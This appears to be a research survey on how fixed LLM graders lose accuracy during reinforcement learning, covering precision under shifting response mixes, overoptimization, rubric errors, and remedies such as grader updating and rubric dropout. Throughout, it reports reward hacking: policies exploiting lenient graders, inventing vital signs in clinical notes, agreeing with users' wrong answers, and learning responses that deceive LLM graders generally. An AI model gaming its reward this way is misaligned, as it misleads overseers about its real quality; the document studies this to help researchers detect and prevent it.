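A fixed grader can become less accurate during training because the responses it grades change. The mix of right and wrong responses can shift, the responses can become unfamiliar to the grader, and training can select responses that the grader grades incorrectly. These changes can occur together, but they affect the usual accuracy measures differently.

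### Mix, unfamiliarity and selection

A change in the mix can alter a measure even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Precision is the share of credited responses that deserve the credit. With $c$ for the share of correct responses and TPR for the true-positive rate (also called recall), it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot c}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot c+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-c)}.$$

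Take a grader that credits 95% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones throughout training:

| Correct responses | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 70% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% |

The grader's J is 0.85 in every row, so precision rises only because the policy improves. If precision falls while the policy improves and recall holds steady, the false-positive rate must have risen. Constant precision can also mean that the false-positive rate has risen. If precision stayed at 70% while the share of correct responses rose from 20% to 50%, the false-positive rate would have quadrupled to 40%.

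Selection can keep precision constant while the grader credits a growing share of wrong responses. Suppose the grader always credits the same 95% of right responses and the same 10% of wrong ones, and the policy can learn the features that these responses share. In the reweighting model used earlier, with a KL coefficient of 0.25, training multiplies the weight of every credited response, right or wrong, by about 55, so precision stays at 70%. The share of correct responses rises from 20% to 67%, but the grader now credits 86% of the remaining wrong responses. If the grader instead made errors at random at the same rates, 88% of responses would end up correct and precision would reach 99%.

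A grader may make more errors as training proceeds because the policy's new responses are unfamiliar to it, or because training selects for responses it misjudges. A policy trained against a different grader can also produce unfamiliar responses, so testing the grader on that policy's responses can help tell the two causes apart. If its error rates have risen there too, the new responses are harder for it to judge. If they have risen only on responses from the policy trained against it, selection is the more likely cause.

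### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured graders on the outputs of models that had not been trained against them. The study used 15 language models, each of which both wrote and graded solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The grader saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

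Graders were much worse at catching the mistakes of stronger models. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it had accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17. Recall was already high for most pairs of grader and solver, and was slightly higher for stronger solvers.

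The comparison used only problems where every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger models were not simply facing harder problems. The stronger models' wrong solutions contained fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions. Instead, an early mistake, such as a missed case, carried through an otherwise coherent argument.

A similar change could happen within one training run as a policy stops making careless mistakes. Suppose a grader marks 5% of careless mistakes and 50% of subtle ones as correct. Its false-positive rate is 14% when four in five wrong responses are careless and 41% when four in five are subtle, even though the grader judges any given response the same way in both cases.

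GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-7B, shrank as the writers became stronger, because both graders missed more of the mistakes. Replacing a small grader with a larger one late in a run may therefore improve grading only slightly.

Problem difficulty mainly affected recall. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so when they got a hard problem wrong, they rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that graders rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. As a policy masters the easy prompts, a larger share of GRPO's training signal comes from the hard ones, where such graders reject more correct answers.

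These results may overstate the problem for rubric graders. A criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" specifies what to look for, so the grader does not have to solve the problem. The two models in the main comparison also come from different families, and Qwen2.5-72B may be more lenient towards solutions by another Qwen model. Shared family cannot fully explain the trend, though, since nearly all graders showed it.

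### Measurements during training

Few studies have tracked a grader's error rates on the outputs of the policy that it is training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* comes close to the rubric case. Besides flipping test results at random, Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model. It read the policy's code and predicted whether each test would pass. Running the tests provided the gold reward. The policy, Qwen3 8B, started at 0.487:

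| Training grader | Best gold reward | Step of best | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | 0.900 | 209 (average) | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 with 30B parameters | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 with 4B parameters | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |

The gold reward of the policy trained with the 4B grader peaked early and then fell, while the grader's rewards rose. This looks like overoptimization, but the comparison is imperfect because the grader's rewards came from training problems and the gold rewards came from held-out ones.

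Both graders had a recall above 90%, and the 4B grader's was slightly higher, but its precision was weak. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85, which implies a precision between roughly 56% and 81%. For example, if 65% of tests truly pass, a grader with a recall of 95% and a precision of 70% credits about 76% of failing tests, and its J is only 0.19.

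The experiment does not show why the 4B grader did worse. Each grader judged the outputs of the policy it had trained, with one run per grader. The 4B grader may have been inaccurate from the start, or its policy may have moved towards programs it misjudged. Having both graders judge outputs saved from both policies at several training steps would help separate these explanations.

Gupta and Joshi cite *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) for the finding that a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution or task, loses accuracy during reinforcement learning if it is not updated. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), another process reward model, trained on 10,000 attempts at a task, gave steadily higher scores while the policy's actual success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests this happened because the policy had drifted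 too far from the attempts used to train the grader, and because there were too few of those attempts.

There is also evidence that training selects for responses the grader scores too highly. Gupta and Joshi report that Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of it had come from wording that the grader favoured.

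Error rates do not always rise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), also covered by the survey, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the amount of false credit did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat rising error rates as a hypothesis for graders that check responses against a reference.

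Direct measurements of rubric graders are rarer still. Mahmoud and colleagues track how many newly credited criteria their stronger panel rejects, a measure related to precision. Wang and colleagues checked their gold grader by hand but give only an average difference, which does not show whether the grader's accuracy changed. To track changes in accuracy, a study would need to measure false-positive and false-negative rates for the same kinds of criteria at several points in a training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs at least at the start and end of training.

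### Why a low average error does not limit the loss

Before training, developers usually test a grader on responses from an existing model. The result only roughly predicts the outcome of training. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison in which graders that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another case, a model-based checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

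A grader can be almost perfect on such a test and still train a policy to earn almost no true reward. Suppose one response in a thousand deserves 0 but receives 1, and the rest correctly receive 0.5. The average error is 0.001, and a random test of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no errors. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy writes the overrated kind of response 99.6% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.002. This again assumes that the policy can learn what the overrated responses have in common.

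Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that shows what the test leaves out. They compare the policy optimized for the grader's reward $\tilde r$ with the one optimized for the true reward $r^*$. Both policies receive a score equal to average true reward minus the KL penalty. If the test responses come from a distribution $\mu$ that includes everything the starting policy can write, the difference between the two scores is at most

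$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\;\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(\tilde r-r^*), \qquad C=\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the optimal policy for the blended reward $(1-t)\,\tilde r + t\,r^*$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. A test can estimate the variance. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio by which optimization can make a response more common than it was in the test. In the example, the variance is about 0.001 but $C$ is nearly 1,000, so the large $C$ offsets the small variance and the small test error guarantees almost nothing. The actual loss can be far below this upper bound.

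Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses has the same weakness. With the grader in the example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses is overrated 63% of the time. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a general result that the loss from choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ responses can grow like $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 n}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ under the starting policy.

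A penalty on KL divergence does not remove the problem. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) shows that a policy trained to stay close to its starting point can still learn to prefer a poor response that won a few comparisons by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the problem to using the same estimated reward first as a prediction and then as a target. Training the policy towards that target changes the data on which the prediction has to hold.

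### Updating the grader

The oldest remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs, retrain the grader, and continue training the policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' work on a helpful and harmless assistant (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as examples for reward models. Each round requires more human judgments and another training run, so the method is slow and expensive.

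Tasks with a checkable outcome can supply the new labels automatically. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* trains a grader on the policy's attempts, trains the policy against that grader, and repeats both steps with the new policy. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* updates its grader during training, using only the policy's outputs and whether each final outcome was right. Rubric tasks usually lack a checkable outcome, so updating the grader requires another source of correct judgments.

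It also matters which outputs receive the new labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, with Qwen3-8B grading their completeness by a rubric. This grader overrated notes that contained invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Such notes were rare before training. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the rubric after seeing eight notes, each with the grader's score and one from a stronger reference model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The policy then trained against the revised grader:

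| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality by the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Starting policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling favours outputs that could become common after optimization. For each output, it finds the highest probability assigned by any policy optimized for a reward within a set distance of the current grader's, then samples outputs in proportion to these maxima. In practice, the researchers train a trial policy against the unrevised grader and sample from it, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. This finds the grader's mistakes by letting the trial policy exploit them, but it requires an extra training run.

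A simpler test of the method used trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and the grader rewarded agreeing with it. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing it against this grader raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the grader on 256 answers sampled from the starting model still left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right. Correcting it on 256 envelope samples instead lowered the error rate to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimized policy exactly, so it provides little evidence of how well the correction would carry over to new questions.

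The clinical result is based on three training runs per method and on a language model's judgment instead of a physician's. It still shows how a rubric revision can fail. Eight correctly labelled notes did not help when they contained too few examples of the mistake that training later amplified.

### Rubrics that change during training

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 updates the rubric and leaves the grading model unchanged, usually because old criteria stop distinguishing between responses. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, rewards from fixed rubrics reached the mid-90s (out of 100) within about 25 steps and stayed there. *DRACO* instead writes new criteria that at least one response in the group is likely to fail. Average rewards in two versions of this method were 66.9 and 74.2, which left more room for differences between responses.

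*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) applies the same idea before every update by writing criteria for the set of responses to be compared. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead adds to an existing rubric. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), a strong outside model compares pairs of responses and turns the differences in quality into new criteria. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate the responses and regrades them before the update. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses GRPO to train the model that writes the rubrics.

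New criteria help fill gaps in the rubric, but they do not necessarily correct the grader. If every response receives credit for a criterion, either all of them meet it or the grader has started to credit responses that do not. Replacing the criterion keeps any false credit out of the reward, but if the grader was wrong, it also removes the incentive to meet a requirement that the policy has not learned. Checking the responses with a stronger grader would show which case applies.

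*MetaRubric* (2026) addresses false credit more directly. It limits the credit for a criterion to what the response covers and supports with evidence. It also pairs each prompt with a version in which one relevant fact has changed, so a response that ignores the facts should fail on at least one of the two. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. But if those failures are really false negatives, the extra weight goes to the criteria that the grader judges least accurately.

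A changing rubric also makes training curves harder to interpret, since a fall in reward can come from worse responses or stricter criteria. *HarnessRL* (2026) separates these causes by grading one recorded group of responses with both the old and the new rubric while the policy stays fixed. The same procedure could measure a new rubric's errors if a trusted grader also judged the recorded responses.

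Updating a grader from the policy's outputs alone can make it less accurate. An extreme case is training without an answer key, where the policy's most common answer to each problem is treated as correct. Early in such a run, most rewards can be right even when the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because the policy's wrong answers were scattered and rarely matched a wrong majority. As the policy's answers become more alike, more of them match the wrong majority answer and are rewarded. In another run they describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. The grader changed with the policy at every step, but it had no outside information to correct mistakes that the policy's answers shared.

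## Training runs with language-model graders on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an ordinary grader's errors, rather than planted flaws, affect rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in each domain, and kept all other settings the same. The panel of three frontier models described earlier supplied the gold reward.

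### The two graders before training

The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. Both graded the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain. The table compares their verdicts with the panel's majority vote:

| Grader and domain | Agreement | False positives | False negatives | Est. FPR | Est. FNR | Est. J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
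| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 14% | 28% | 0.59 |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 28% | 15% | 0.57 |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6% | 13% | 0.81 |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 8% | 8% | 0.84 |

The first three columns are the published shares of all verdicts. The last three are rough conversions that assume the share of criteria truly met equals the panel's average score for the untrained policy, about 25% on medical prompts and 30% on science prompts.

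J is well above zero in every row. If these errors were random, the weak grader would slow learning but not make the policy worse.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. The new credit is wrong if all three panel models reject it. Let $N_k$ be 1 for a newly credited criterion and $X_k$ be 1 for one that the panel unanimously rejects, with both 0 otherwise. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that is wrong:

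$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k X_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Under the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. In medical runs with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak grader also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

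The weak grader's reward kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's reward peaked earlier and then fell. On medical prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360. On science prompts, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then fell to 0.353.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provides a separate check. The medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the gain, but the scores it lists give 19%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

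The medical run with the weak grader therefore resembles the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured with learned reward models, though its decline is shallow. When training stopped, the policy was still clearly better than the untrained one by both measures.

### Testing the exploitation rate

The exploitation rate can be high even if the policy exploits nothing, because new credit contains a disproportionate share of random errors. Suppose the policy has stopped changing, so it truly meets the same criteria at every evaluation, while the grader makes fresh random errors each time. Most correctly credited criteria already had credit 25 steps earlier, so they cannot be newly credited. A verdict can change only if the grader was wrong at one of the two evaluations. With FP and FN for the shares in the table above, the expected exploitation rate is

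$$\frac{\mathrm{FP}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{\mathrm{FP}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})+\mathrm{FN}\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}.$$

For the weak grader on medical prompts, this is 64%, almost exactly the level that the run reached late in training.

At the other extreme, the policy writes such different responses each time that the earlier verdict on a criterion says nothing about the current one. New credit is then a random sample of all credit, and the expected rate is 37%. The following table gives both baselines, which are original calculations from the published error rates:

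| Run | Measured rate | Baseline: responses vary freely | Baseline: policy frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39% to 65% | 37% | 64% |
| Weak, science | 63% to 75% | 43% | 79% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21% | 18% | 62% |
| Strong, science | 19–28% | 17% | 70% |

The baselines are approximate because a credit counts as wrong in them if a majority of the panel rejects it. They would be somewhat lower under the unanimity rule.

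The share of new credit that is wrong can also rise because the policy's real improvement slows. Suppose the grader wrongly gives new credit for 50 criteria in every interval. Early in training, the policy also learns to meet 78 other criteria per interval, so 39% of the new credit is wrong. Later it learns to meet only 27, and the share rises to 65% even though the grader makes the same number of errors.

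The rise from 39% to 65% is therefore weak evidence of exploitation by itself, but the two reward curves are stronger evidence. If the grader's error rates stayed constant, the average proxy reward would equal FPR + J × gold reward, so it would stop rising when the gold reward did. Fewer false negatives could raise the proxy reward without any exploitation, but false negatives made up only 4% to 7% of the weak grader's verdicts. Since the proxy reward rose sharply, a growing false-positive rate probably explains most of the gap.

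The medical policy trained with the strong grader is a partial control. Its HealthBench score barely changed after step 300, so its gains had largely run out too, yet its exploitation rate did not climb towards 62%. A lack of further gains is apparently not enough to raise the rate. The control is incomplete because the two policies may have differed in how much their responses varied. If the weak grader made responses more uniform, fewer criteria would truly change status between evaluations, and random errors would account for a larger share of the new credit.

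A flat curve also does not show that the strong grader is safe from exploitation. If about a fifth of new credit is wrong in every interval, wrong credits can still accumulate. The run ends at around step 475, and the policy might have found a way to exploit the grader if training had continued. The measure also misses any error that the panel shares with the grader.

Some of the errors attributed to the strong grader may be the panel's. In the earlier comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 out of 100 on medical prompts, within the range of the panel models, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel is therefore a better reference for judging the weak grader than the strong one. Each setting also had only one training run.

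As a control to separate noise from exploitation, researchers could sample two sets of responses from the same saved policy and compute the exploitation rate between them. No training happens between the two sets, so the result would be the noise baseline for that policy and grader.

### Which mistakes earn credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the grader had accepted each criterion, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types, each with two subtypes. The examples in this table are invented and use the bicarbonate question from earlier:

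| Type | Subtype | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%) | One required part missing | 32.9% | Credits the working that leads to 780 mEq without the safer dose |
| | Too few items listed | 3.1% | Credits two risks when the criterion asks for three |
| Implied content treated as stated (34.6%) | Claim inferred from context | 17.9% | Reads "start low" as an explanation of partial correction |
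| | Reason or qualification missing | 16.6% | Credits the advice to go slowly without the reason for it |
| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Right topic, wrong claim | 21.1% | Credits any discussion of dosing as the 150 mEq recommendation |
| | Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Accepts a different blood value as the base deficit |

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed between domains or during training. The policy apparently learned to produce more responses that nearly met a criterion, which both graders marked leniently, rather than discovering one special trick.

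Unlike the biases that Wang and colleagues planted, these errors also have no obvious marker in the text, so searching the training log for a suspicious phrase might not reveal them. Splitting each compound criterion into separate requirements could prevent at most about a third of these errors.

The stability of the mix may be partly an artefact of the method. The prompt told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of the failure, without mentioning the topic, so two errors with quite different causes in the text could receive the same description.

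### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no second grader. It measures how far the policy has learned to write the same response without seeing the rubric as it would if shown the rubric.

At each evaluation, the policy receives a prompt $x$ together with its rubric $C$ and writes ten responses. The same policy then computes the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, of each response $y$ with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the average difference:

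$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big].$$

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy internalizes the rubric. At a gap of −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it.

This comparison works only if the responses written with the rubric stay good, which they did in both runs with the weak grader. On medical prompts, their panel reward stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, compared with at most 0.38 for responses written without the rubric. Even the untrained model met most criteria when it could read them.

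The gap tracked the panel reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within runs. Both measures rise early in training, which inflates these correlations, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. In all four runs, the two peaks were within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the gap stopped growing or began to shrink midway through training, while the proxy reward showed no corresponding change.

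The benefit of stopping at the right time was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward gave up 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel reward, while choosing it by the gap gave up at most 0.13%. The signal also treats the rubric as the target, so it cannot detect errors in the rubric itself.

### When the rubric is wrong

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad response, because the rubric may omit something important. This rubric error is a bias in the sense used earlier. Every grader that applies the rubric accurately shares it, so more accurate grading does not remove it.

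To measure rubric error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare responses from before and after training, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

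| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The composition of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that reward being correct or avoiding a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

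Grader error made the policies' overall ratings fall further. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 points in the science runs. The strong grader therefore prevented more than half of the loss in both domains, and rubric error probably caused much of the rest.

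The instructions for judging without a rubric may exaggerate that remainder, because they tell judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response. Long lists with several mistakes are the trained policy's main weakness, so judges with more neutral instructions might have favoured the untrained policy less often.

The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. As a policy met more content criteria, its responses contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the criteria met (−0.008). Longer responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

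On HealthBench prompts, judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained policy, but only in 57% of the comparisons that had a winner. The responses also grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, which may explain the weaker preference. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects on HealthBench to its more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics cannot explain this result because the policy never trained on them and the judges did not see them.

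A rubric can also reward a specific answer that the evidence does not support. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks in which the supplied documents do not support the requested answer. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, a figure the documents do not contain. A generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. A response with that answer scored 100, while an honest response that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

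Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics and a strong model write responses designed to exploit them. They counted an attack as successful if a dishonest response scored at least as high as an honest one. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 harder tasks, rubrics written to reflect the limits of the evidence were never exploited, so exploitation was avoidable on those tasks.

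The success rates depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. Three versions of that check, applied to the same 45 responses, gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error. The study shows that exploitable rubric errors are common in such tasks, but not how often a policy would find them during training.

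One possible remedy is to look for flaws in a rubric and repair them before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a poor response that earns full credit and another revise the rubric until the response loses credit, for up to seven rounds. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on repaired ones. The experiments compare finished policies, so they do not show whether the repairs delay or prevent a decline during training.

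### Accurate graders that policies still exploited

A grader's accuracy on fixed responses can be misleading even when the standard is clear. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied graders that compare mathematical answers with an answer key. Rule-based programs almost never accepted wrong answers but rejected many right ones in unfamiliar formats. According to Gupta and Joshi, these programs recognised 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. A language model fine-tuned for grading was more accurate on fixed responses because it recognised more of the unfamiliar formats.

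During training, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader, and near step 450 that grader's rewards diverged from those of a trusted grader. Training with the rule-based program led to lower final accuracy, but its rewards did not diverge in this way. This fits the earlier theory, since the program's errors were mostly false negatives, which never reward a wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi report that in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled graders that write out a judgment, while graders that only classify the answer remained robust. The survey also covers runs with language-model graders in which the policy collapsed onto empty or fixed outputs that the grader accepted as correct.

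Fixed tests can also underrate a grader. In another study from the survey, a checklist-based grader was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes a more specific test that predicts which of a grader's known flaws a policy will exploit.

Policies can also exploit a reference grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and trained smaller graders on its preferences. Policies easily exploited the smaller graders that gave a verdict without first reasoning in writing. Policies trained with the graders that did reason first received high scores from the reference grader, which would normally count as success.

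Closer inspection showed that these policies had learned to write responses that deceive language-model graders in general. The responses also did well on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model grader too. Gupta and Joshi cite a win rate of 89.6% on its creative writing prompts.

An exploitation rate based on the same gold grader would have missed this, because it counts only credits that grader rejects. The smaller graders had learned from the gold grader's verdicts, so they probably inherited some of its errors. GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The three models on their panel come from different developers, which makes an error common to all three less likely. But OpenAI developed both GPT-OSS-120B and one of the panel models, GPT-5.4, so those two may share some errors.

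### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constantly changing reward is harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold reward on two separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

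Without any remedy, the decline was much steeper than in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, at least in science. The 8B policy's gold score in science peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 21.5 points by step 600. In medicine, it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. All late science responses reached the length limit, so truncation may account for part of the fall in science.

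The training grader's error rates late in a run can be calculated from the published verdicts at step 600. GPT-4o-mini accepted 81% of the medical criteria that the gold grader rejected and 95% of those that the gold grader accepted, which gives a J of only 0.14. For science criteria, the rates were 80% and nearly 100%, which gives a J of about 0.19. If these errors were random, the policy would still have improved, but slowly. Its gold score fell, so the errors must have favoured worse responses.

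Rubric dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step but always keeps at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and the selection changes when the prompt returns. Because the grader still judges the whole rubric in one request, the method adds no grading cost. For the 8B policy, the averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

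| Criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical criteria wrongly credited | Science gold score | Science criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. At step 600, the training grader accepted 74% of the science criteria that the gold grader rejected, down from 80%. In medicine, the share fell only from 81% to 79%. The peak gold score hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science.

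If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, every response's average lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, before division by the standard deviation. A response that owes its lead to a grader error therefore keeps its average advantage relative to the others, which may explain why the effect is limited. Dropout also adds noise, especially to responses whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

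For example, suppose one response leads its group by 10 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 points for the first response and about 1.6 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than that of broad improvements, but they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

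Dropping criteria individually works less well if a rubric repeats a requirement. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear in only 12.5% of updates. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It raised gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both domains and all three model sizes.

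The largest limitation is that nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the medical setting at 4 billion parameters, where two runs with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so one of the two repeats showed no benefit. The three-point difference between the repeats is as large as the biggest medical gain in the study. It also affects the largest gain from block dropout, which was measured against the weaker repeat. The gains of six to seven points in science at 8 billion parameters are more convincing, but they have not been repeated.
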